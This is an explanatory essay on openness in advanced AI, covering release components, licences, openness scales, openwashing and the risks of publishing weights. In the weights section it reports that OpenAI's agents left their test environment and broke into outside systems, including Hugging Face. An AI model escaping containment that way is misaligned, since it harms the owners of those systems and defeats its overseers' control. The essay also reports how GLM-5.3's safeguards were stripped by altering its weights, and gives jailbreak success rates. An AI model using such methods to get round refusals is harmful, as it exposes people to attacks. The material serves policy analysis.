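# Openness and Secrecy in Advanced AI: Releasing Weights, Methods and Research Findings

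## What a developer can release, to whom and on what terms

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far a developer lets other people obtain, use, inspect and alter a model and the materials used to make it. The term comes from software, where "open source" means that anyone may read a program's source code, change it and pass it on. That idea fits AI models badly, because their behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusts during training rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote.

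OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on their own servers and sell access to them. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France, let anyone download their models' weights but withhold the training data. A few universities and non-profit institutes publish the weights, the training data and the code. People call both these institutions and the three companies that release weights "open", although the institutions release much more.

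### What each stage of development produces

Suppose a company sets out to build a language model called Heron. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides such a project into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. Along the way the company ends up with several components, which are things it could release or withhold separately.

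Heron's developers begin by collecting text and images from the internet, removing duplicates and harmful material, and converting the rest into a standard format. Someone who obtained only this training data could search it for copyrighted books, private details or the answers to well-known tests, and could train a different model on it, but could not put questions to Heron. Many published image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so each user has to download the images themselves. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for Apertus, a family of models that two Swiss universities and a supercomputing centre develop openly. Some of the web addresses were on security blacklists, and the repeated requests eventually led internet providers to block an internet address shared with other users of the supercomputer.

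A developer can also release its code. Training code uses the data to adjust the model, and inference code runs the finished model. Someone with the code alone can study the design, borrow parts of it and look for mistakes, but has no model to run. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues write in *Beyond Release* (2025) that code which depends on a company's private software libraries will largely not run for anyone else.

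Pre-training is the expensive stage. The training code shows the model billions of examples and, after each batch, adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the model's units, so that its predictions improve slightly. Leading developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anyone with Heron's weights, some inference code and enough hardware can run the model, examine its inner workings and change it. If the company publishes the weights, Heron becomes an open-weight model, even if everything else stays secret. A model counts as "open-source AI" only if the developer also releases code and information about the data, and people dispute how much information is enough.

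While training, the developers also learn which mixture of data works, what order to present it in, and which settings keep a long run from failing. This knowledge is called the method, or the recipe when it covers a whole training run. It does not produce a model by itself. Xu and colleagues published their recipe, but repeating just the main training runs of their latest upgrade, which added images and sound to existing models, would take about 2 million hours of chip time. A published method is therefore most useful to those who already have a data centre, such as rival companies, while published weights are useful to far more people.

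The company tests Heron before launch and watches how people use it afterwards. The test questions, scoring programs and results make up the evaluation evidence. A finding is something the company learns from this evidence or from any other research, such as a measured risk or a software flaw. Xu and colleagues report that on one test of short factual questions, their models attempted more than eight in ten and made up an answer to roughly six or seven in ten. A reader can act on that finding without using the model, but checking it requires the test and some access to the model.

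According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), someone who has only the weights, only the training code or only the dataset cannot rebuild a model or confirm that the stated training procedure produced the released weights. Even someone who has all 17 components on a checklist from the Linux Foundation, a software non-profit, might not be able to rebuild a model that matches the original bit for bit.

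### Fine-tuning

Most of the argument about openness concerns weights, partly because changing a finished model takes little computing power. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Heron's developers use it in post-training to turn a base model, which only continues a text, into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Someone with the weights can use the same technique to teach the model legal drafting or a minority language, or to remove its refusals.

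A common shortcut called low-rank adaptation keeps the cost of fine-tuning low by training only a small set of added numbers. Suppose one layer holds a table *W* of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, about 67 million. The user leaves *W* unchanged and adds a correction to get *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Only the 262,144 numbers in *B* and *A* need training, about 0.4% as many as in *W*. Solaiman and colleagues note that such shortcuts can somewhat reduce performance.

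Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop it from helping with harmful tasks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users did this, and standard tests often did not detect the change.

A customer can fine-tune a model without having its weights. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model that customers could fine-tune through the company's servers. The customer supplies the training examples and the company keeps the altered weights, so the company can inspect the examples and reject some before training.

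### Use through a server and use after download

A person who opens a chatbot uses a model without having a copy of it. The request goes to the company's computers, which apply any filters the company has installed, run the model and send back an answer. Programmers can also have their own software send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the weights still stay on the company's computers. The company can log what people ask, close an account, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model.

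Once a user has downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this. The user gains privacy, a version that stays the same and the freedom to alter it, but may receive fewer safeguards. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A filter that runs as a separate program does not come with the weights. A downloaded copy of Heron would have only the safeguards its developers had trained into it, and fine-tuning can remove those.

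Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even in a compressed form. Those chips cost about $200,000, not including servers, and the figure for DeepSeek v3 was $256,000. Newer models are not necessarily more demanding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that a compressed version of Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's more recent chips. People who cannot afford such machines rent them or pay another company to host the model. An open-weight model can therefore be used through an API too, though its developer no longer decides who may offer one.

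Nobody can recall weights after publication, because every copy of the file works as well as the original without any connection to the developer. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete its own copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept or reposted the file can continue to use it. Corrections are hard to enforce for the same reason. The Apertus project asks people to accept a use policy before they download, and uses the same registration to send them updates, but it cannot make anyone install them.

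### What, to whom, when and under what licence

The word "open" combines four separate choices: what to release, to whom, when and under what licence. Heron's developers could choose differently for each component. They might publish the weights, show the safety tests to a government agency and keep the training data secret. A release profile lists what is open, restricted or secret for each component.

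The smallest group of recipients is the company's own staff. Outside evaluators, government bodies and selected customers may receive restricted access, which lets them use or inspect a system under conditions that determine how much they can learn. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) observes that a company may monitor evaluators who use its API and may revoke their access. The same paper argues that outsiders cannot verify a developer's safety claims without the training data and post-training methods.

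In two releases from October 2026, developers let people use a model before publishing its weights. Mistral first gave a preview of Large 4 to testers, whom it described only as governments and enterprises. It then used customer feedback to train the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights. The model's score on a test of coding agents had by then risen from 28% to 41%, so the public received a stronger model than the early testers had. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were out. Moonshot also said that it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

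Staged release means releasing in steps, with time between them to look for harm. Whether Mistral's three weeks or Moonshot's twelve days count as staged release depends on what the companies did in that time, which the dates alone do not show. Timing relative to competitors also matters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores, and on 3 December put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

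A licence sets out what recipients may do. Heron's weights could go out under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both of which let people use, change and resell a work if they keep the notice. Other developers write their own terms. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives several examples:

- The licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell use of the model, above a threshold of $20 million.
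- GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, requires a security review above $10 billion.
- Llama 4 obliges users to display the words "Built with Llama".

Custom licences with rules on acceptable use covered 17.8% of the models counted in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

It is unclear how far such terms are legally binding. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, and a computer set the weights. The same paper considers copyright in weights unlikely, though there is no settled precedent, and Lambert remarks that courts have not tested many of the custom terms. Enforcement is also a problem. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. A licence can restrain a law-abiding company but offers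 little protection against someone who never meant to comply.

One release may need several licences. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) considers licensing separately for each component and finds it most contested for models, because weights are not source code. The weights and code of Apertus 1.5 are under Apache 2.0, while datasets from other suppliers keep their original terms.

### Access and information

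Access to a model, meaning the ability to use or examine it, is different from information about how its developer built it, what the tests showed and what happens in use. A chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users who know nothing about it beyond its answers.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners, scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators, and the mean was 41. OpenAI and Google earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Companies that release weights can also score poorly, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) did. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), found companies most opaque about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Releasing weights does not fill these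 gaps, because weights contain no list of training documents or count of users. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry describes a typical case, in which the weights are on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0 but there is no information about the pre-training or fine-tuning data.

Open-weight developers as a group outscored closed ones in every domain of the Stanford index. But the open-weight group has only five members, and IBM's score of 95 raises its average considerably.

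A developer can also publish information about a model without giving outsiders access to it. Bengio and colleagues class Google's Flamingo as fully closed because outsiders cannot use it in any form, but Google's researchers published a paper explaining how they built it.

### Three tests

Whether openness is one decision or several comes down to three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

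Any scale that ranks every release by openness, such as the six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), depends on a decision about how much each component counts. Some pairs can be ranked without that decision, because one release is plainly more open than another if it is at least as open on every component and more open on at least one. Apart from its registration step, Apertus 1.5 is more open than Mistral Large 3 in this sense, since both offer weights under Apache 2.0 and Apertus also offers the data. But suppose Heron's developers publish its weights and keep their methods secret, while a competitor publishes its methods and keeps its weights secret. Neither release is at least as open as the other on every component, so ranking them requires deciding how much weights count relative to methods.

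Developers do not always open weights, data and methods together. If they did, a single scale would describe them well enough, even if nothing forced them to do so. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of its data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Apertus shows that a developer can release both the weights and that account.

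Releasing one component of a model can also expose others. Anyone who downloads the weights can work out the model's size and much of its design, so releasing them reveals part of the method. Even if the developer keeps the weights on a server, a competitor can train another model on the answers the model produces, a technique called distillation. Traits may also spread this way unintentionally. The Apertus 1.5 models sometimes claim that another company created them, although Xu and colleagues checked the models' post-training data and found no other provider's identity in it. They suspect the cause is text from other companies' models, either in the web pages they collected or in the published reasoning examples they used.

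## One scale of openness or several separate choices

People who compare AI releases usually place each model on a line from closed to open. Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, drew the best-known version in 2023, using systems announced over the previous five years. Google's image generator Imagen was at the closed end, because nobody outside the company could use it. Next came staged release, which OpenAI used in 2019 for its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months. The remaining levels were hosted access through a website or app, access through an API, downloadable weights and, at the open end, systems whose developers released every component. According to Solaiman, more openness makes audits and outside research easier but risks harder to control.

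The 2026 safety report has a similar line with seven options:

| Bengio and colleagues | What outsiders can do | Nearest level in Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Fully closed |
| Hosted access | Use the model in one app or website | Hosted access |
| API access to the model | Send it requests from their own software | API access |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt it on the developer's servers | API access |
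| Open-weight | Download, run and alter it | Downloadable |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Also study and reuse the training materials, within the licence | Fully open |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | Fully open |

Staged release has no row of its own because it describes a timetable. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, for example, until the full model was available to download.

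Solaiman gave the language model BLOOM as an example of a fully open system, but Bengio and colleagues put it one step lower because its licence restricts what people may use it for. The first five options in the table depend on what an outsider can do with the model, while the last two also depend on other components and on the licence. The table therefore ranks BLOOM above DeepSeek-R1, which comes without its training data or training code but under a licence that allows any use. A company would rank DeepSeek-R1 higher if BLOOM's licence forbade its product.

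Neither line determines who gets access. A developer could let fifty chosen researchers download the weights, or let anyone send requests to a server, and it is hard to say which is more open. Solaiman treated who gets access as a further choice that a developer can make at several of the levels, and warned that the gradient does not capture the many components and details of a release.

### Lists of components

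The alternative is to list what a developer can open and describe each item separately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which predates the arguments about downloadable chatbots, considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A laboratory could disclose what its system can do but hide how it works, or publish a safety technique but keep the code secret. The list leaves out weights, which now dominate the debate, but includes goals, which have no place on either of the lines above.

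Later lists are more technical. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) drew on a meeting of more than 40 specialists organised by Mozilla and Columbia University. It separates artefacts (datasets, code and weights) from their attributes, such as a licence or documentation. BLOOM is hard to place on a single scale because its artefacts are unusually open but its licence is not. *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, uses three axes. Two of them, the materials a developer publishes and the permissions that go with them, roughly match this distinction. The third, production context, covers how people organise the model's development and upkeep, including whether a company that publishes everything under a generous licence still makes every decision about the next version alone.

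*Untangling AI Openness* (2026), by the legal and technical scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, has the longest of these lists, with eight entries: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Each can be open to different degrees. Among datasets, for example, anyone can use the web archive Common Crawl, the image collection ImageNet is free only for non-commercial use, and most medical datasets are closed. System prompts are the standing instructions that set a chatbot's tone and limits. Anthropic publishes them for its Claude models but keeps the models' weights secret, while OpenAI and Google do not publish their system prompts. Computing power and labour differ from the other entries because a developer cannot publish a data centre or its staff. They affect what other people can do with a release more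 than what the release contains.

The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation leads, turns a list of components back into a ranking. It has three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the final weights, the architecture and documentation such as a technical report and test results.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, testing and running the model.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them and versions of the weights from partway through training.

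*Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains* (Kalra, 2025) explains that the framework separates completeness (which components the developer has released) from openness (what their licences allow). Each of its classes includes everything in the class below, so a developer cannot make up for missing weights with extra data. A company that published all its data and methods but withheld the weights would not reach even the lowest class. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was in Class III in January 2025.

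### The dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative wanted a definition that a system either meets or fails. Its Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running the model. The developer need not release the training data, but must provide enough information about it to build a substantially equivalent model, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the rule. Kalra writes that this information covers where the data came from and how the developer processed it.

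Critics think this abandons the main point of open source. In ordinary software, the source is the form in which a programmer would choose to make changes. Smith and colleagues report the argument that training data plays this role in AI, because the weights encode statistical patterns taken from it. An example from Basdevant and colleagues supports the critics. If some of the data turns out to be fraudulent, or someone withdraws consent to its use, there is no simple way to remove it from the finished model without retraining, which requires the data. A contributor to a thread on the Initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, complained that Mistral could release weights under the Apache 2.0 licence and gain a reputation for openness while withholding the data and code behind them.

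Defenders of the rule answer that a developer often has no right to publish the data, because of privacy law, other people's copyright or the limits of consent. A rule that required publication would exclude a medical model trained on patient records, even if its makers released everything else. Defenders can also point out that people who adapt a model nearly always fine-tune the weights rather than retrain from the original text, so for most changes the weights are the form a programmer would choose.

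Both sides are right about different uses. Someone adapting a model needs the weights, and someone checking or rebuilding it needs the data. The compromise is also hard to enforce, because the only sure way to test whether a description of the data is good enough is to pay to build an equivalent model.

### What a single score requires

Suppose the developer of release A publishes the weights and half of its findings. The developer of release B publishes its whole method and all of its findings but keeps the weights. Neither publishes data. Mark each component from 0 (secret) to 1 (fully open), in the order weights, methods, data, findings:

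A = (1, 0, 0, 0.5)

B = (0, 1, 0, 1)

To turn each row into one number, somebody has to decide how important each component is. If the importance values add up to 1, the score is the sum of the marks, each multiplied by its component's importance.

| Importance of weights, methods, data, findings | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

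The first set of importances might suit a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines, and the second a university group that wants to learn how to train one. In general, A scores higher whenever the importance of weights is greater than the importance of methods plus half the importance of findings. The importance of data doesn't affect the comparison, since neither developer released any data.

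Assigning the marks takes judgement, because some results matter more than others. A developer that publishes nine reassuring test results and withholds one alarming result has released less than 90% of what matters. Adding up the marks also assumes that a component is worth the same whatever else is released, but training code is much more useful to someone who also has the data.

The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-funded project, scores models against one set of criteria. Kalra, writing for the index, accepts that each criterion matters more to some groups than to others. Academic researchers want to reproduce results, so they need code, data, weights and documentation. Lawyers care about licences and records of where the data came from. Hospitals and banks need a model that their own staff and regulators can audit, even if the public never sees it. Musicians and artists want to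 know whose work went into the model and who gets credit. Other indices measure different things. Schrepel and Potts (2025), in *Measuring the openness of AI foundation models*, built theirs from 18 variables that concern only the licence.

Kalra concludes that all these groups are best served when developers release everything. A complete release does rank first, no matter how much importance one gives each part. But most releases are incomplete, and this result does not help rank them against each other.

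A release can also score highly on openness even if few people are able to use it. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, imagine an organisation that builds a language model for a minority dialect and releases the weights, code, data and documentation under a licence that permits every use. The release would be at the top of every scale in this section, but speakers of the dialect might be unable to pay for the computing power to adapt the model, or might not know that they are allowed to. Paris and Rismani therefore distinguish the properties of a release from the actions it makes possible and from the effects its makers hope for, such as greater independence for the community. Most indices measure only the properties, presumably because a developer controls them and an outsider can check them.

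### Which components developers open together

If all developers released components in the same order, say weights first, then methods, then code and data, any sensible scoring system would produce the same ranking of their releases. Nobody would need to decide how important each component is.

The profiles of five well-known models come close to this pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names OLMo (from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI), BLOOM and the older research model Pythia as models whose entire training pipeline is public. Xu and colleagues released Apertus 1.5 almost as completely, apart from its use policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from August 2025, are open-weight. Nobel and colleagues found that the Claude 4 generation's weights, code and data were private, and Mozilla lists the newer Claude Fable 5 as closed.

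| Model | Weights | Training code | Training data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Open | Open | Open | Published |
| Apertus 1.5 | Open after agreement to a use policy | Open | Open | Published |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Secret | Secret | Partly published |
| gpt-oss | Open | Secret | Secret | Architecture published, the rest mostly secret |
| Claude Fable 5 | Secret | Secret | Secret | Mostly secret |

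Each model in the table is at least as open as the one below it in every column, apart from the use policy for Apertus. The table leaves out findings because all five developers publish some test results and differ mainly in which ones they publish.

Nobel and colleagues studied a larger sample, searching the websites, licences, code repositories and Hugging Face pages of ten leading models. They counted a component as private if they found no sign of it. Six of the ten had public weights, and the same six had public inference code, which is unsurprising because weights are of little use without code to run them. Only Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B had public training code, and it was also the only model with even partly open training data. Ongoing records of use and performance were private for all ten.

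No published study appears to have measured how strongly the openness of one component predicts that of another, but these ten models allow a rough calculation. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two components are always open or closed together, the correlation between public weights and public inference code is 1. The correlation between public weights and public training code is only 0.27, because five of the six developers that released weights kept their training code private. The correlation between public weights and disclosure of the type of chip used in training is 0.41. With ten models, a different answer for one or two of them would change these figures considerably, and the sample consists of famous models rather than typical ones.

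Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 also cannot be ranked by openness without deciding how much each kind of disclosure matters. Google named the hardware behind Gemini 2.5 but kept the model closed, while Alibaba published Qwen3's weights but did not name its hardware. Hardware details matter much less than weights, but the comparison shows that one developer can release more of a model's files while withholding information that another discloses. Anthropic's published system prompts are another example. Google's Flamingo, a closed model with a published method, resembles release B in the example above.

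Other surveys agree that weights usually come without the training materials. *Instella* (2025), which describes a fully open model from the chip company AMD, contrasts OLMo and the small model SmolLM with most open-weight models, whose developers withhold the training data, the training pipeline and the settings they used. Mozilla compared sixteen open releases and found that none had the required account of its data. Its criteria are slightly confusing, though, because the ten points printed beside the comparison come from the Open Source Initiative's much older definition for software and do not mention training data.

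A company's choice for one model is a poor guide to its choice for the next. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the architecture, hardware, training data or method. In August 2025 the company released both the closed GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss. Google has both the closed Gemini and the open-weight Gemma, and xAI released the weights of Grok 1 but not those of Grok 4.1. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) found that, as of August 2025, companies tended either to release the weights of only their older or smaller models or to delay releasing those of their best. In Mozilla's September 2026 chart, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open, but the chart needed a separate category for weights that a developer had promised and not yet released.

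### Misleading claims of openness

The word "open" is attractive and has no fixed meaning, so companies can get credit for openness while releasing little. Critics call this openwashing. The usual example is Meta's Llama, which the company promoted as open source. Nobel and colleagues object that Meta did not publish the training data or training code, that its use policy prohibits various applications, and that any company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate licence. They also cite a 2024 survey by the linguists Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of 40 text generators that their makers described as "open" or "open source". Roughly the bottom third offered the weights but little or no detail about anything else.

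An open licence can bring legal as well as reputational rewards, since the European Union's AI Act exempts some models under free and open-source licences from certain documentation duties. A familiar licence can also mislead people about how open a model is. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence the Initiative has approved, but that this does not mean they meet its definition of open-source AI. The licence covers only what the developer chose to publish and does not require it to publish more.

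Some defenders of the term "open source" object to recognising degrees of openness. One contributor to *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* argued that formally recognising degrees helps openwashers, who can then claim to be open to some degree. On this view, only a pass-or-fail test protects the term. But a pass-or-fail result doesn't show why a system failed. BLOOM fails because of its licence, Llama because of its licence and missing components, and Claude on nearly everything. The same contributor sensibly proposed a table listing the available components, with a final column for whether the system meets the definition. Readers could then see at once that a model had failed and what was missing.

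### When one scale is good enough

A single scale is easy to use. Solaiman used one to plot five years of releases and show that developers had become more restrictive after GPT-2, and that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open than larger ones. Eight separate charts would have made the trend harder to see. Nobel and colleagues object that treating AI as either open or closed makes outright prohibition look like a natural policy, but a scale with six or seven positions largely avoids this problem.

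The better argument for one scale is that weights may matter so much that the rest is secondary. In the scoring example, if weights count for more than half of the total, every release with fully open weights scores above every release with secret weights, whatever the other components score. The other components then only decide the order within each group. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes a similar division. It mainly distinguishes closed models from those that come with complete weights, a description of the architecture and enough code to run them and see the probability of every possible output. It argues that the extra information companies supply about closed models generally does not solve the problems those models cause for research.

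For some practical purposes, access to a model's weights is enough. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. *Openness as Antidote* (2026), from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, reports that Hugging Face could not work out the extent of the breach with closed models from American companies and turned to a Chinese open-weight model to analyse and contain it. Whether the developer had published that model's training data made no difference during the attack. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards also needs the weights but not the details of how the model was trained.

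But other people have good reasons to give weights less than half the total. A rival developer may learn more from a detailed method than from another finished model. Researchers who suspect that a model was trained on a test's questions need to search its training data, which is why *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* recommends open-source models over those that are only open-weight. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on their books also needs information about the data, which gpt-oss's weights do not supply.

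## Whether to release model weights

Developers disagree most sharply about weights, because a person who has them can run and alter a model without anyone's permission. The case for withholding the weights of a very capable model has four premises:

1. Release is irreversible.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. The model adds a dangerous ability beyond what people could already get elsewhere.
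4. Attackers gain more from that ability than defenders do.

The conclusion depends on all four. For example, if an equally capable model is already available to download, withholding another one prevents little harm, even if its safeguards are weak. The argument also applies only to weights, so a developer could accept it and still tell the public where the training data came from.

Most of the evidence from 2026 is about hacking, which testers can measure in simulated networks without hurting anyone. Evidence on biological weapons is much harder to collect safely.

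### Irreversible release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently gives up control over who uses the model and how, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Copies also spread quickly. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026. By 2 September, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, about 441,000 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

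One objection is that the danger may fade even though the released file lasts forever. Software companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit, and newer models overtake it, so a model that alarms people in 2026 might be harmless by 2028.

A test on the day of release can underestimate what people will eventually do with a model's weights. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, with no new base model. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had the starting point for that improvement, although they lacked Z.ai's training tasks and computing power.

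A company cannot take back model weights once it has published them. This is a better reason to delay release than to refuse it forever, because a company that waits can still publish the weights later.

### Removing safeguards

The refusals a developer trains into a model are the only safeguards that come with the weights, and they are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The most effective technique, which alters the weights, cost about $4,400 in computing, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% before, and did no worse on science questions.

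Some attackers would not need to alter a model to misuse it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests it was given. But the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step, without an obviously malicious purpose.

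Defenders of open weights reply that the safeguards on closed models fail too. Criminals already trade stolen API keys and prompts that get around refusals, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes. But a company that discovers such a trick can block it for all its users and close the accounts involved, whereas Z.ai cannot do this for copies of its model on other people's machines.

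Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models. This is limited evidence about the quality of the two companies' safety training because, according to Vonk, two of the three techniques need a kind of access that Anthropic does not give its customers. Anthropic's result mostly shows that keeping the weights on a server protects a model.

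### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases the weights minus the expected harm if it does not:

marginal risk = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release)

Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. It is not zero even if the developer withholds the weights, because attackers have other models and other tools.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developers of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, are considering releasing its weights. If they don't, criminals will attempt 200 serious intrusions a month, 5% will succeed, and each success will cost the victims $1 million. The expected harm is 200 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a month. If they do, criminals will make 300 attempts a month and 6% would succeed without better defenses, which raises the expected harm to $18 million. But defenders will use Heron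 too, and the flaws they fix will stop a third of the attacks that would have succeeded, reducing the harm to $12 million. The marginal risk of release is therefore $2 million a month.

If defenders stopped half of the attacks instead of a third, the harm would fall to $9 million and the release would make people safer on balance. The break-even point is about 44%.

The harm from releasing Heron also depends on how soon criminals would get an equally capable model anyway. If another company is going to publish one four months later whatever Heron's developers do, releasing Heron adds $2 million a month to the expected harm for only those four months, or $8 million in total. But a small chance of disaster can outweigh this. If the release also created a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, it would add another $100 million a month to the expected harm. Nobody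 can measure such a small probability reliably, which is one reason why people who agree about the hacking tests still disagree about release.

Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that open-weight models had already come close enough to the best closed ones to settle the matter. If that is right, the marginal risk of one more release is small. But this calculation can mislead when each developer repeats it. Suppose ten releases each raise expected harm by 10% over the previous level. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet total expected harm rises by about 160%. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for one company deciding about one model, but a government choosing a rule for every company has to consider the combined effect of their releases.

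Estimates of marginal risk also depend on which alternative the open-weight model is compared with. Government testers often compare it with closed models whose filters the developers have switched off for the test. This shows how far behind the open model is, but not the marginal risk of releasing it, because most attackers cannot get the unfiltered closed models.

### How far behind open-weight models are

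Using two kinds of test, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest were meant for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

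The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks to test on. The larger gap still fits an argument in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open-weight models keep up better on benchmarks than as agents working through varied situations.

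AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But the results may overstate how well models would do against a defended network, because the simulated network has no defenders who notice an intrusion and respond.

CAISI came to a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 with different tests, after downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. On ExploitBench, each model receives 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and earns partial credit for each stage of an attack it completes. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. CAISI also combined its results from several tests into one scale, on which a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 50% chance would become 91%. On this scale, GLM-5.2's hacking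 ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

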